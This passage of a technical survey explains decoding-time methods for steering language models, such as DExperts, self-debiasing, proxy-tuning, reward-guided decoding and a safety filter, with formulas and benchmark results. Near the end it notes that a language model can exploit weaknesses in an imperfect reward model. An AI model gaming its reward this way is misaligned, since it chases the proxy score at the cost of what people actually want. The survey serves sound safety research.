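Liu and colleagues guided GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with GPT-2 models of three sizes. They trained the anti-experts on about 160,000 Jigsaw comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the experts on 1.4 million that no annotator had called toxic. They used each method to generate 25 continuations for each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, except PPLM, which they ran on only 1,000 prompts because it was so slow. They scored toxicity with Perspective and measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL. The last three columns give the share of distinct single words, word pairs and word triples.

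| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Words | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25.45 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 32.58 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The expert writing by itself | 0.464 | 0.485 | 40.61 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Further pretraining on clean text | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31.21 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
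| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60.03 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.191 | 0.352 | 52.02 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38.20 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, medium guides | 0.125 | 0.307 | 32.51 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32.41 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

DExperts had the lowest toxicity, and with medium or large guides its perplexity was close to that of further pretraining, a training-time method. Guides with 124 million parameters reduced toxicity as much as guides the size of the base model, but perplexity was higher.

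The DExperts researchers ran the comparison with GeDi themselves, so it may favour their method. They chose $\alpha = 2$ after weighing toxicity against fluency, but ran GeDi at its recommended settings with the guide that Krause and colleagues had released. Those settings penalise repeated words, which pushes the text away from words to which GPT-2 assigns high probability and probably accounts for part of GeDi's perplexity of 60. It's less clear that better settings would have closed the gap in toxicity without raising perplexity further.

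Human raters saw a smaller effect. They compared single continuations from DExperts and GPT-2 for 120 prompts. They chose DExperts' as less toxic 10% more often than GPT-2's and found the two equally fluent. The small difference isn't surprising, since most single continuations of a harmless prompt are harmless with or without guidance.

A replication study, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), counts individual outputs instead. DExperts lowered the share of outputs with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more from 4.2% to 0.0%. This agrees with the original finding, though rejection sampling could also have corrected a rate that low with little extra compute.

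### What the expert and the anti-expert contribute

The expert alone was hardly less toxic than GPT-2. It had learned to write like a polite online commenter. The anti-expert writes in the same style, so dividing one model's probabilities by the other's cancels most of what they share. For the same reason, GeDi's guide, which was trained on film reviews, doesn't make every text about films.

Liu and colleagues also tried using the base model in place of the expert, which gives the logits $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$. This version needs no examples of acceptable text, and its output was still less toxic than GeDi's. But perplexity doubled, and the share of distinct word triples fell from 0.85 to 0.73. They attribute this to a less effective contrast. The base model was trained on web pages and the anti-expert on comments, so the ratio probably penalizes informal language as well as abuse.

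Avoiding one attribute is also a poor way to obtain its opposite. Liu and colleagues tested this on prompts that GPT-2 Large had continued negatively 25 times out of 25. With only a negative anti-expert, 4.4% of the new continuations were positive. Adding a positive expert and raising $\alpha$ increased this to 36.4%, compared with 26.8% for GeDi. On neutral prompts, 94.5% of DExperts' continuations were positive, compared with 86.0% of GeDi's. The classifier that judged sentiment was trained on the same collection of film reviews as DExperts' guides, which may have helped DExperts. However, retraining GeDi's guide on those reviews made GeDi slightly worse, and human raters preferred DExperts' attempts to turn negative prompts positive.

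The guides don't need much data. Liu and colleagues trained a pair on 40,960 tokens per model, or about 650 comments each, which took around three minutes on one GPU. The pair lowered toxicity to about GeDi's level. Someone with a different idea of harmful language could therefore train a guide on a few hundred examples.

DExperts also worked on GPT-3 Ada, a small model in OpenAI's GPT-3 series, despite the API's limit of 100 tokens. It reduced toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same result as on GPT-2, even though the guides came from a different model.

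### Using a prompt as the anti-expert

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, need no second model and no training data. They run the base model twice, once on the prefix $x$ and once with a sentence in front of it that invites the unwanted text, such as "The following text contains a threat:". Words that become more likely after this sentence are suspect, and the program lowers their probability:

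$$\tilde P(v \mid x) \propto P(v \mid x)\,e^{\lambda \min(0,\,\Delta(v))}, \qquad \Delta(v) = P(v \mid x) - P(v \mid \text{invitation}, x).$$

Words that become less likely get a factor of 1, so their probabilities relative to each other don't change. To avoid several attributes at once, the program runs one invitation for each attribute and uses the lowest $\Delta$.

Asking a model directly for harmless text, such as text that is "not racist", would steer it toward the subject of racism. The model has learned from people's writing, and people rarely call a text "not racist" unless it has something to do with racism. Language models of the time also handled negation badly.

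Unlike DExperts, self-debiasing uses the difference between two probabilities rather than their ratio, so it mostly affects common words. At $\lambda = 50$, a word whose probability doubles from 5% to 10% keeps about 8% of its weight. A word whose probability rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, keeps about 64%, even though its rise is the stronger sign of a threat.

On the 1,225 challenging prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, self-debiasing with $\lambda = 100$ lowered the share of GPT-2 XL's continuations that Perspective classified as toxic from 61.1% to 29.5%. Blocking 403 offensive words lowered it to 44.5%. Self-debiasing also raised perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 17.5 to 21.4, because it suppressed harmless words too. In a sample of 100 prompts, human raters judged 39.0% of the ordinary continuations toxic and 19.7% of the self-debiased ones, and found the self-debiased text slightly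 more fluent.

The method depends on the model recognizing what the invitation describes. When Schick and colleagues tested whether models could detect six unwanted attributes in text, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, GPT-2 XL was 72.7% accurate, and the 11-billion-parameter T5 was 87.3% accurate. Larger models should therefore work better as their own anti-experts.

### DetoxiGen

Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, replace the written invitation with a learned one. Their method, DetoxiGen, puts 100 trainable vectors in front of the text, where the embeddings of ordinary tokens would go. Training on Jigsaw's toxic comments adjusts only these vectors, so the base model and the anti-expert share all their other weights. With $P_{\text{tox}}$ for the anti-expert's probability, the new weight of a token is

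$$P + \alpha\,(P - P_{\text{tox}}) = P\left(1 + \alpha - \alpha\,\frac{P_{\text{tox}}}{P}\right),$$

and the program sets negative weights to zero. Niu and colleagues use $\alpha = 5$. A token that the anti-expert would never write then gets six times its weight, and one that both find equally likely keeps its weight. The program removes any token that is at least 1.2 times as likely under the anti-expert. DetoxiGen is thus partly a filter, and a small difference between the two models is enough to block a word.

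Niu and colleagues report that DetoxiGen had a toxicity probability of 0.115 and a perplexity of 27.5 on GPT-2 Large, both better than DExperts' 0.128 and 32.4. But their figures for the older methods are identical to those in the 2021 paper, and Perspective's scores change over time. On their own set of 1,000 validation prompts, DetoxiGen again scored 0.115, but unguided GPT-2 Large scored 0.400, compared with 0.520 in the older figures. Relative to these baselines, DetoxiGen cut toxicity probability by 71% and DExperts by 75%. DetoxiGen cut average maximum toxicity by 49% and DExperts by 40%, so these figures don't establish that either method removes more toxicity.

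DetoxiGen does worse when the anti-expert is a different size from the base model. GPT-2 XL had a toxicity probability of 0.124 with an anti-expert based on itself and 0.230 with one based on the smallest GPT-2. DExperts had no such problem with small guides, probably because it compares two small models, so the weaknesses they share cancel. DetoxiGen compares the anti-expert with the base model, so the ratio also reflects the difference in their abilities.

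### Classifier-free guidance

The same arithmetic can make a model follow its prompt more closely. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, took the technique from image generation. They run the model with the prompt $c$ and without it, and combine the results:

$$\tilde P(v \mid x_{<t}, c) \;\propto\; P(v \mid x_{<t}) \left(\frac{P(v \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(v \mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

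Despite its name, the method contains an implied classifier. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(v \mid x_{<t}, c)}{P(v \mid x_{<t})} = \frac{P(c \mid x_{<t}, v)}{P(c \mid x_{<t})},$$

so the ratio measures how much the token raises the probability that the text is a reply to this prompt. The prompt has the role of the attribute. Here the ratio is a change in probability, as in exact conditioning, and not a change in odds as in DExperts, because the denominator covers all contexts and not just the opposite class.

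At $\gamma = 1$, the formula gives the model's ordinary response to the prompt, and guidance begins above 1. Suppose "dragon" has a probability of 0.001 without the prompt and 0.02 with it. Its weight before rescaling is $0.001 \times 20^{1.5} \approx 0.09$ at $\gamma = 1.5$. At $\gamma = 3$ the weight is 8, which gives "dragon" nearly all the probability after rescaling.

Whether this helps depends on the task. At $\gamma = 1.5$, the original LLaMA 7B improved from 73.6% to 81.3% on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, its accuracy fell from 56.0% to 52.7%, and the three larger LLaMA models also got worse. This may be because LAMBADA answers depend on the passage, while trivia answers depend on what the model already knows. On programming problems, a small code model solved slightly more on the first attempt at $\gamma =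 1.1$ (11.8% against 11.0%) but fewer within 100 attempts (20.1% against 22.0%), because guidance reduced the variety of its programs.

The denominator can also come from a second prompt that describes what to move away from. Sanchez and colleagues tested this on GPT4All-J, an early open chatbot that tended to ignore changes to its standing instructions. They used the default instructions as the negative prompt and an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response, as the positive one. At $\gamma = 3$, people thought the guided reply followed the edited instructions better 75% of the time. Its relevance to the user's question didn't suffer at that strength, but declined from $\gamma = 4$. The 75% result was the best of the strengths tested, and the study collected only 611 votes across all of them, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

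### Proxy-tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the DExperts formula to imitate fine-tuning. The expert is a small model after tuning, the anti-expert is the same model before tuning, and $\alpha$ is 1. The method adds the difference between their logits, which represents what tuning changed, to the logits of a large untuned model.

In the main test, Llama 2 7B and its chat version guided the untuned Llama 2 70B. AlpacaFarm measures how often GPT-4 preferred the tested model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. GSM consists of arithmetic word problems, and ToxiGen prompts the model to continue a list of hateful statements. TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions, and its column gives the share of answers that were both true and informative.

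| Model | AlpacaFarm | GSM | Toxic on ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 81.3% |
| 70B untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 85.1% |
| 70B chat | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 79.6% |

Liu and colleagues calculate that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70B model and its chat version, averaged over these tests and a multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. This figure overstates the method's strength, because the untuned model often doesn't answer the question at all, a problem the 7B chat model already fixes on its own. On GSM, the 70B chat model beats the 7B one by 29 points, and proxy-tuning recovers only 9 of them. But on TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned model did better than the directly tuned one, perhaps because direct tuning damaged some of the model's knowledge.

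The large model added little on coding problems. A 7B model specialized in Python solved 68.9% of one set of problems within ten attempts. Guiding the 70B model with it raised the score to 70.7%, but on another set the score fell from 53.6% to 50.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model's general training doesn't help much once the small model has specialized.

The ratio's lack of a ceiling is useful here. After fine-tuning on GSM's worked solutions, the small expert ended each answer with four hash signs and the result. The guided models used this format in over 99.7% of their answers, though they would hardly ever have used it without guidance. Restricting sampling to the base model's most probable tokens, as in the original DExperts, could have blocked it.

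Liu and colleagues also guided GPT-3.5. Its API returned only the five most probable tokens, which limited them to multiple-choice questions, and they used questions about recent news. Guiding GPT-3.5 with Llama 2 7B before and after further training on news articles raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The further-trained Llama scored only 37.2% by itself, so a weak model can supply knowledge that a stronger one lacks. But the team had retrieved the articles using the test questions, which made the task easier than keeping a model up to date in general.

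*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) applies proxy-tuning to newer open models as a baseline, with Qwen3-8B as the proxy for Qwen3-14B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as the proxy for a 32-billion-parameter one. The standard method requires all the models to share a vocabulary, which often restricts it to a single model family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this restriction by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. This allowed a tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 model, each with one billion parameters, to guide Llama 3.1 8B. The combination consistently did better than either the untuned Llama or the small tuned model alone, but these comparisons don't show how close the method comes to tuning Llama directly.

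## From class probabilities to rewards and value functions

The methods so far steer text using the probability that the finished text has an attribute. Many qualities of a chatbot's answer, such as helpfulness, come in degrees and don't fit a yes-or-no label. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually on people's choices between two answers, to give each finished text $x$ a number $r(x)$. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model's weights during training so that its texts get higher rewards. A reward can also guide decoding, and conditioning on an attribute is a special case of this.

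### The best distribution for a given reward

Maximizing the reward alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the average reward is highest when the model always writes the single best-scoring text. This is true even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. If $q$ is the new distribution over whole texts, the objective is

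$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P) = \sum_x q(x) \log\frac{q(x)}{P(x)}.$$

A large $\beta$ makes it expensive to move away, so it means gentle guidance. To find the best $q$, define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_x P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x)}{P(x)} + \beta \log Z$. Putting that into the objective leaves

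$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So $p^*$ is the unique best choice.

Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ as the evidence. If $r(x) = \beta \log P(a \mid x)$, the evidence is $P(a \mid x)$, the constant $Z$ is $P(a)$, and $p^*$ is the target distribution $P(x \mid a)$. A strict rule corresponds to a reward of 0 for texts that obey it and minus infinity for the rest. If the reward is instead $\log P(a \mid x)$, then $p^*(x) \propto P(x)\,P(a \mid x)^{1/\beta}$, where $1/\beta$ is an exponent like GeDi's $\omega$ but applies once to the whole text. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for AI agents, with the agent's whole sequence of steps in place of the text.

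Reinforcement learning and guided decoding can therefore aim at the same distribution, $p^*$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the base model's weights to approximate $p^*$, while guided decoding leaves them unchanged and tries to sample from it. Korbak and colleagues stress that this separates two kinds of failure, a reward that doesn't match what people want and a method that fails to sample from $p^*$.

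The formula also shows that, as guidance gets stronger, each further gain in reward requires a larger increase in KL divergence from the base model. If the rewards of the base model's texts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $p^*$ raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so doubling the gain quadruples the divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention that earlier reinforcement learning experiments had found roughly this pattern, but they don't explain it.

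### The value of an unfinished text

To sample from $p^*$ one token at a time, add up $p^*$ over all texts that begin with a given prefix. The total is the base model's probability of the prefix, times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the base model's ways of finishing it, divided by $Z$. Writing that average as $e^{V/\beta}$ defines a *value function*:

$$V(x_1 \dots x_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[e^{r(x)/\beta} \,\big|\, x_1 \dots x_t\big].$$

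Dividing the total for the prefix with the new token by the total for the prefix without it gives the next-token rule:

$$p^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,e^{(V(x_1 \dots x_t) - V(x_{<t}))/\beta} \;\propto\; P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,e^{V(x_1 \dots x_t)/\beta}.$$

When $r(x) = \beta \log P(a \mid x)$, the factor $e^{V/\beta}$ equals $P(a \mid x_1 \dots x_t)$, the exact factor from Bayes' rule.

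The exponential in $V$ gives the best ways of finishing the text more weight than a plain average would, because $p^*$ makes them more likely. $V$ approaches the average reward as $\beta$ grows, and the highest reward still possible as $\beta$ shrinks toward zero. Most practical methods nevertheless estimate the plain average, $\bar V = \mathbb{E}[r(x) \mid x_1 \dots x_t]$.

The difference can change which token is favoured. Suppose that $\beta = 1$ and the base model starts with A or B equally often. Every text that begins with A gets a reward of 1. After B, the second token leads to a reward of 3 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 1 after A and 0.75 after B, which favours A. But the average of $e^r$ is 2.72 after A and $0.25e^3 + 0.75 = 5.77$ after B, so $V$ is 1 for A and 1.75 for B, which favours B.

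| Finished text | Reward | Base model | Guided by exact $V$ | Guided by average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any ending | 1 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| B, good ending | 3 | 0.125 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| B, bad ending | 0 | 0.375 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| **Average reward** | | 0.88 | 2.09 | 1.70 |
| **Objective $J$** | | 0.88 | 1.45 | 1.32 |

The average reward undervalues B because it is calculated as if the base model will choose the second token without guidance, and the base model picks the bad ending three times in four. When the second token is also guided, the bad ending follows B only 13% of the time.

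### ARGS: a reward model for finished text

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) guides decoding with an ordinary reward model. Training uses pairs of finished answers to the same prompt and adjusts their rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, so that $1/(1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)})$ matches the probability that people prefer the first answer. To choose a token, ARGS appends each of the base model's ten most probable candidates to the text so far and scores each result with the reward model. It adds $w$ times this reward to the base model's score for the candidate, then picks the candidate with the highest total or samples according to the totals.

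This resembles the next-token rule with $w = 1/\beta$, but it uses the reward of an unfinished text in place of its value. The reward model isn't trained to score a fragment such as "To reset your password, first" by the quality of the answers that begin this way. It may give the fragment a low score because there are no instructions yet, so the guide may favour tokens that make the text look complete or pleasant immediately.

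The main test used LLaMA 7B as the base model, a 2023 model that the team had fine-tuned on preferred answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. The reward model agreed with people on 74.58% of held-out pairs. ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. This percentage means little by itself because training determines only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would not affect training but would shrink the gain to about 1%.

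The gain was about 1.1 points. By the reward model's formula, people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 75% of the time when the difference is that large. GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts and rated ARGS's as good or better 64.33% of the time. The figure was 55.33% against nucleus sampling. Both figures include ties, so ARGS may not have won more comparisons than it lost against nucleus sampling.

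The average reward of ARGS's text started to fall when $w$ became too large. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole answer. An imperfect reward model can't explain this decline, because the same model guided the text and scored it. The more likely cause is that the model's scores for unfinished texts are poor estimates of their value.

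### Reward-Augmented Decoding: training on prefixes

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, train the reward model on unfinished text, as FUDGE does with its classifier. Their method, RAD, is the one that SASA competed with in the tests on Llama 2. The reward model is a GPT-2 Small with a single output $\rho$ between 0 and 1. For a training text of $l$ tokens with reward $r$, the loss is

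$$\frac{1}{S_l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(\rho_t - r)^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{l(l+1)}{2},$$

where $\rho_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens. As with FUDGE, the prediction for each prefix becomes an average over the endings in the training data, which for toxicity are human comments.

The formula also skews this average toward short texts. $S_l$ is 55 for a text of 10 tokens and 5,050 for one of 100, so the short text's label gets about 92 times as much weight at any prefix the two share. If short comments tend to be ruder than long ones, the model will overestimate how likely their shared openings are to lead to rude comments.

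During generation, RAD adds $\lambda\rho$ to the logits of the base model's top 20 or 50 tokens. (Deng and Raffel call this multiplier $\beta$, which is $1/\beta$ in the notation used here.) The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so $\lambda$ has to be large. At $\lambda = 100$, a reward difference of 0.01 between two candidates multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by 2.7, and a difference of 0.1 multiplies them by 22,000. With strong guidance, even slight errors in how the reward model ranks the candidates can change which token is sampled.

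Deng and Raffel repeated the detoxification test from the DExperts paper on GPT-2 Large. These are the results with 20 candidates:

| Method | Toxicity probability | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.257 | 0.384 | 11.31 |
| GeDi | 0.055 | 0.242 | 60.03 |
| DExperts | 0.021 | 0.201 | 32.41 |
| RAD, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.076 | 0.265 | 12.54 |
| RAD, $\lambda = 50$ | 0.014 | 0.183 | 13.06 |
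| RAD, $\lambda = 100$ | 0.005 | 0.148 | 13.70 |
| RAD, $\lambda = 300$ | 0.001 | 0.099 | 19.97 |

The older methods have lower toxicity here than in their own papers because Deng and Raffel rescored the texts with the 2023 version of Perspective. RAD had the lowest toxicity in the test, but its advantage in perplexity comes partly from the sampling settings. Choosing from only 20 candidate tokens keeps perplexity low, and increasing the number to 50 raised it from 13.06 to 17.62 at $\lambda = 50$. Unguided GPT-2 Large also had a perplexity of 25.45 in the DExperts test and 11.31 in this one. Compared with the unguided model in the same test, DExperts raised perplexity by 27%, and RAD raised it by 15% at $\lambda = 50$ with 20 candidates.

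On LLaMA 65B, the same small reward model had less effect. Toxicity probability fell from 0.215 to 0.081 at $\lambda = 100$. At $\lambda = 500$, it fell to 0.019, but perplexity rose from 10.42 to 28.64. Deng and Raffel suggest that the mismatch between LLaMA's and GPT-2's tokenizers distorted the reward model's scores.

### Controlled Decoding: values under the base model

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, show when the average reward is the right guide. They consider a single token and ask which distribution gives the best trade-off between a higher $\bar V$ and a small KL divergence at that token. The answer is

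$$q(v) \;\propto\; P(v \mid x_{<t})\,e^{\lambda \bar V(x_{<t}, v)}.$$

This is optimal if the guide intervenes only once and the base model writes the rest. A program that applies the rule at every token breaks that assumption and can make a worse choice, as in the earlier example, where the average reward favoured A over B.

Controlled Decoding trains a separate network, the *prefix scorer*, to estimate $\bar V$, and does so in two ways. One version, CD-FUDGE, applies FUDGE's training to answers written by the base model, with rewards instead of labels as targets. This avoids RAD's problem of learning from endings the base model didn't write. But a long prefix usually occurs only once in the data, so its target is a noisy estimate based on a single ending.

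The other version, CD-Q, uses NADO's consistency condition that a prefix's value is the average of the values after its next token. The target for each prefix comes from the scorer's current predictions for the next tokens, and the real reward is used only at the end of the text. CD-Q can therefore learn from text by any writer. But because the targets are estimates, an error near the end of a text can spread to earlier prefixes.

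The prefix scorer can also choose among blocks of text. The base model writes $K$ alternative blocks of $M$ tokens, the program keeps the highest-scoring one, and the process repeats from there. This method can show text after $M$ tokens, whereas ordinary best-of-$K$ sampling must first finish $K$ whole answers. In tests with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, choosing by blocks matched the reward of best-of-$K$ while using a $K$ up to ten times smaller.

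A smaller $K$ doesn't necessarily keep the output closer to the base model. Choosing the best of $K$ samples causes a KL divergence of at most $\log K - (K-1)/K$, and these limits add up over successive blocks. The limit is 2.7 for one choice among 40 whole answers, but 6.4 for ten successive choices among four blocks each. Mudgal and colleagues focused on divergences below 10 because the guided model showed clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point.

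### Scoring every candidate in one pass

ARGS and RAD append each candidate to the text and score the results separately, which restricts them to a short list. GenARM, a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues, avoids this by using a language model as the reward model. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, build on it and give the formula. The reward of a text is the sum of its log-probabilities under the reward model $P_r$:

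$$r(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_r(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

Training raises this sum for the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other. During generation, the program samples from

$$q(v) \;\propto\; P(v \mid x_{<t})\;P_r(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

One pass of the reward model gives $P_r$ for the whole vocabulary, as with GeDi's guide. Each token has its own share of the reward, so the program never has to score a partial answer as if it were finished.

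However, the rule doesn't account for how closely the two models' predictions will match later in the text. Suppose both models give A and B equal probability as the first token, and their predictions are identical after A. After B, the base model nearly always generates a word to which $P_r$ gives almost no probability, and vice versa. Every text that begins with B then has a tiny weight under $p^*$, but the rule still samples B half the time. Also, unlike DExperts, the formula has no anti-expert in the denominator to cancel the guide's general stylistic tendencies.

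Banerjee and colleagues make the reward model depend on weights for five qualities: sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgmental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness. A user can change these weights without retraining anything. Besides guiding decoding, their full system edits the base model's parameters to weaken harmful behaviour.

ARM, by Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, is closer to RAD. It processes the prefix once and outputs a reward for every possible next token. The amount of computation no longer grows with the number of candidates, but the network has to score each token without first processing the text that contains it.

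### Value-Filtered Decoding: intervening only below a threshold

Reweighting changes the probabilities at every token, including in answers that would have been fine anyway. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, wanted to leave such answers alone. Their reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, so the value $\bar V$ of a prefix is the probability that the base model would finish it safely. The method blocks tokens whose value is below a threshold $c$ and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged:

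$$q(v) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} P(v \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } \bar V(x_{<t}, v) \ge c, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Of all distributions that never choose a token below the threshold, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. To write a token, the program does the following:

1. It draws a token from the base model as usual.
2. A small network reads the base model's hidden state and estimates the value of the text with this token added. If the estimate is at least $c$, the program keeps the token.
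3. If not, the program draws 39 more tokens and keeps the first one that passes.
4. If none passes, it takes the token with the highest estimate.

**Safety with exact values.** Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never makes the answers to a prompt less safe on average, provided that at least one token passes at every step, because removing the lowest values from an average can't lower it. Exact values would also guarantee that the filter produces only safe answers whenever a first token passes. Once a prefix has a value of at least the threshold $c$, at least one next token must too, since the prefix's value is an average over the next tokens. A finished answer has a value of either 0 or 1, so any threshold above zero blocks every unsafe ending.

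Even then, the filter wouldn't sample from the target distribution. In the two-branch example from the beginning, the value is 0.9 after A and 0.1 after B, and exact conditioning chooses A 90% of the time. With $c = 0.05$, the filter allows both and acts only on the last token, so A and B come out equally often, as with the late check. With $c = 0.2$, it always chooses A.

**A limit on unnecessary interventions.** Let $p$ be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely. Of the answers that would have been safe, the share that the filter disturbs is at most

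$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p},$$

averaged over prompts. For $p = 0.9$, the limit is 11% at $c = 0.5$ and 2.8% at $c = 0.2$. The proof uses the ratio between the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers and its probability among safe ones. If the answer is going to be safe, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected next value always equals its current one. Ville's inequality says that such a quantity ever reaches a level $L$ with probability at most $1/L$. The value falls below $c$ exactly when the ratio rises above $\frac{(1-c)\,p}{c\,(1-p)}$, which gives the formula.

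In practice, the small network estimates the value, and its estimates were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on a standard measure of calibration. Neither proof holds for such estimates. To restore the limit on interventions, the team had the base model answer 1,000 held-out prompts, kept the safe answers and recorded the lowest estimated value in each. They then set $c$ as high as they could while intervening in no more than about a fraction $\alpha$ of these answers.

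This procedure, *conformal risk control*, keeps the expected rate of unnecessary interventions at or below $\alpha$ however poor the estimator is. It requires the new prompts to come from the same population as the held-out ones, which might not be true if someone designs prompts to defeat the filter. It also guarantees nothing about safety, because a useless estimator would stay within the same limit without blocking the right tokens.

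**Results.** Einbinder and colleagues tested small open models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three collections of prompts. On HH-RLHF, 84% of the unguided answers were harmless. The filter gave these results:

| Allowed rate $\alpha$ | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the unguided answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
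| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

At $\alpha = 0.05$, the filter produced no measurable improvement. At $\alpha = 0.45$, it reduced harmful answers from 16% to 6.5% but changed 56% of all answers. Only 16% had been harmful, so roughly 40% of all answers were harmless ones that it changed. The method is more selective than its competitors, which changed every answer, but it still made many unnecessary changes when it improved safety substantially.

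The decline in helpfulness may be less serious than it looks. The automatic judge counted an answer as helpful if it complied with the request, even a request for help with a crime. Some of the decline therefore comes from refusals that most people would want.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the value network's training data and judged the final answers. Its judgments matched the researchers' on 256 of 280 examples (91.4%). Its errors could account for much of the measured 6.5% harm rate, or the true rate could be higher if it missed the same kinds of harm in the training data and the final answers.

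At the same level of safety, the filter's answers were more similar to the base model's than those from ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter had no advantage in the trade-off between safety and helpfulness. In a direct comparison on the three collections, 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5% of the filter's answers were harmless, compared with 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5% for Controlled Decoding. But Controlled Decoding ran at $\lambda = 0.2$, the weakest of its five settings. Since values lie between 0 and 1, that setting can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22%.

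This comparison was part of a test of how well the methods tolerate errors in the value estimates. In theory, an error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, while every error enters the exponential in Controlled Decoding. When the team added noise as large as the natural variation in the estimates, the filter's share of harmless answers fell by 1 to 3.5 points on two collections and by 8.5 points on PKU-SafeRLHF. It stayed above Controlled Decoding's share in 14 of 15 comparisons. The noise also had little effect on Controlled Decoding, perhaps because its guidance was so weak.

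Filtering made some individual answers safer and others less safe. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unguided model gave advice on planning a theft, while the filtered model discussed jewelry collecting. When asked about Molotov cocktails, the unguided model declined to answer, but the filtered model began to describe how they are made. Changing a token changes the text that follows, and the estimator may not detect in time that the new text is worse.

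These harm rates can't be compared with those of GGRO, the other safety method from 2026, because its test forced every answer to begin by agreeing to the request.

### Over-optimizing an imperfect reward

Even perfect sampling from $p^*$ is only as good as the reward. Korbak and colleagues describe reward models as proxies for what people want, with weaknesses that a language model can exploit. The data also limit a reward model's accuracy, because people often disagree about which answer is better. In two studies Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed with one another on 68% and 72% of comparisons.

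Suppose the reward model's score is $r(x) + \epsilon(x)$, where $r$ is the true quality and $\epsilon$ is the error. The guided distribution is then

$$q(x) \;\propto\; P(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}\,e^{\epsilon(x)/\beta},$$

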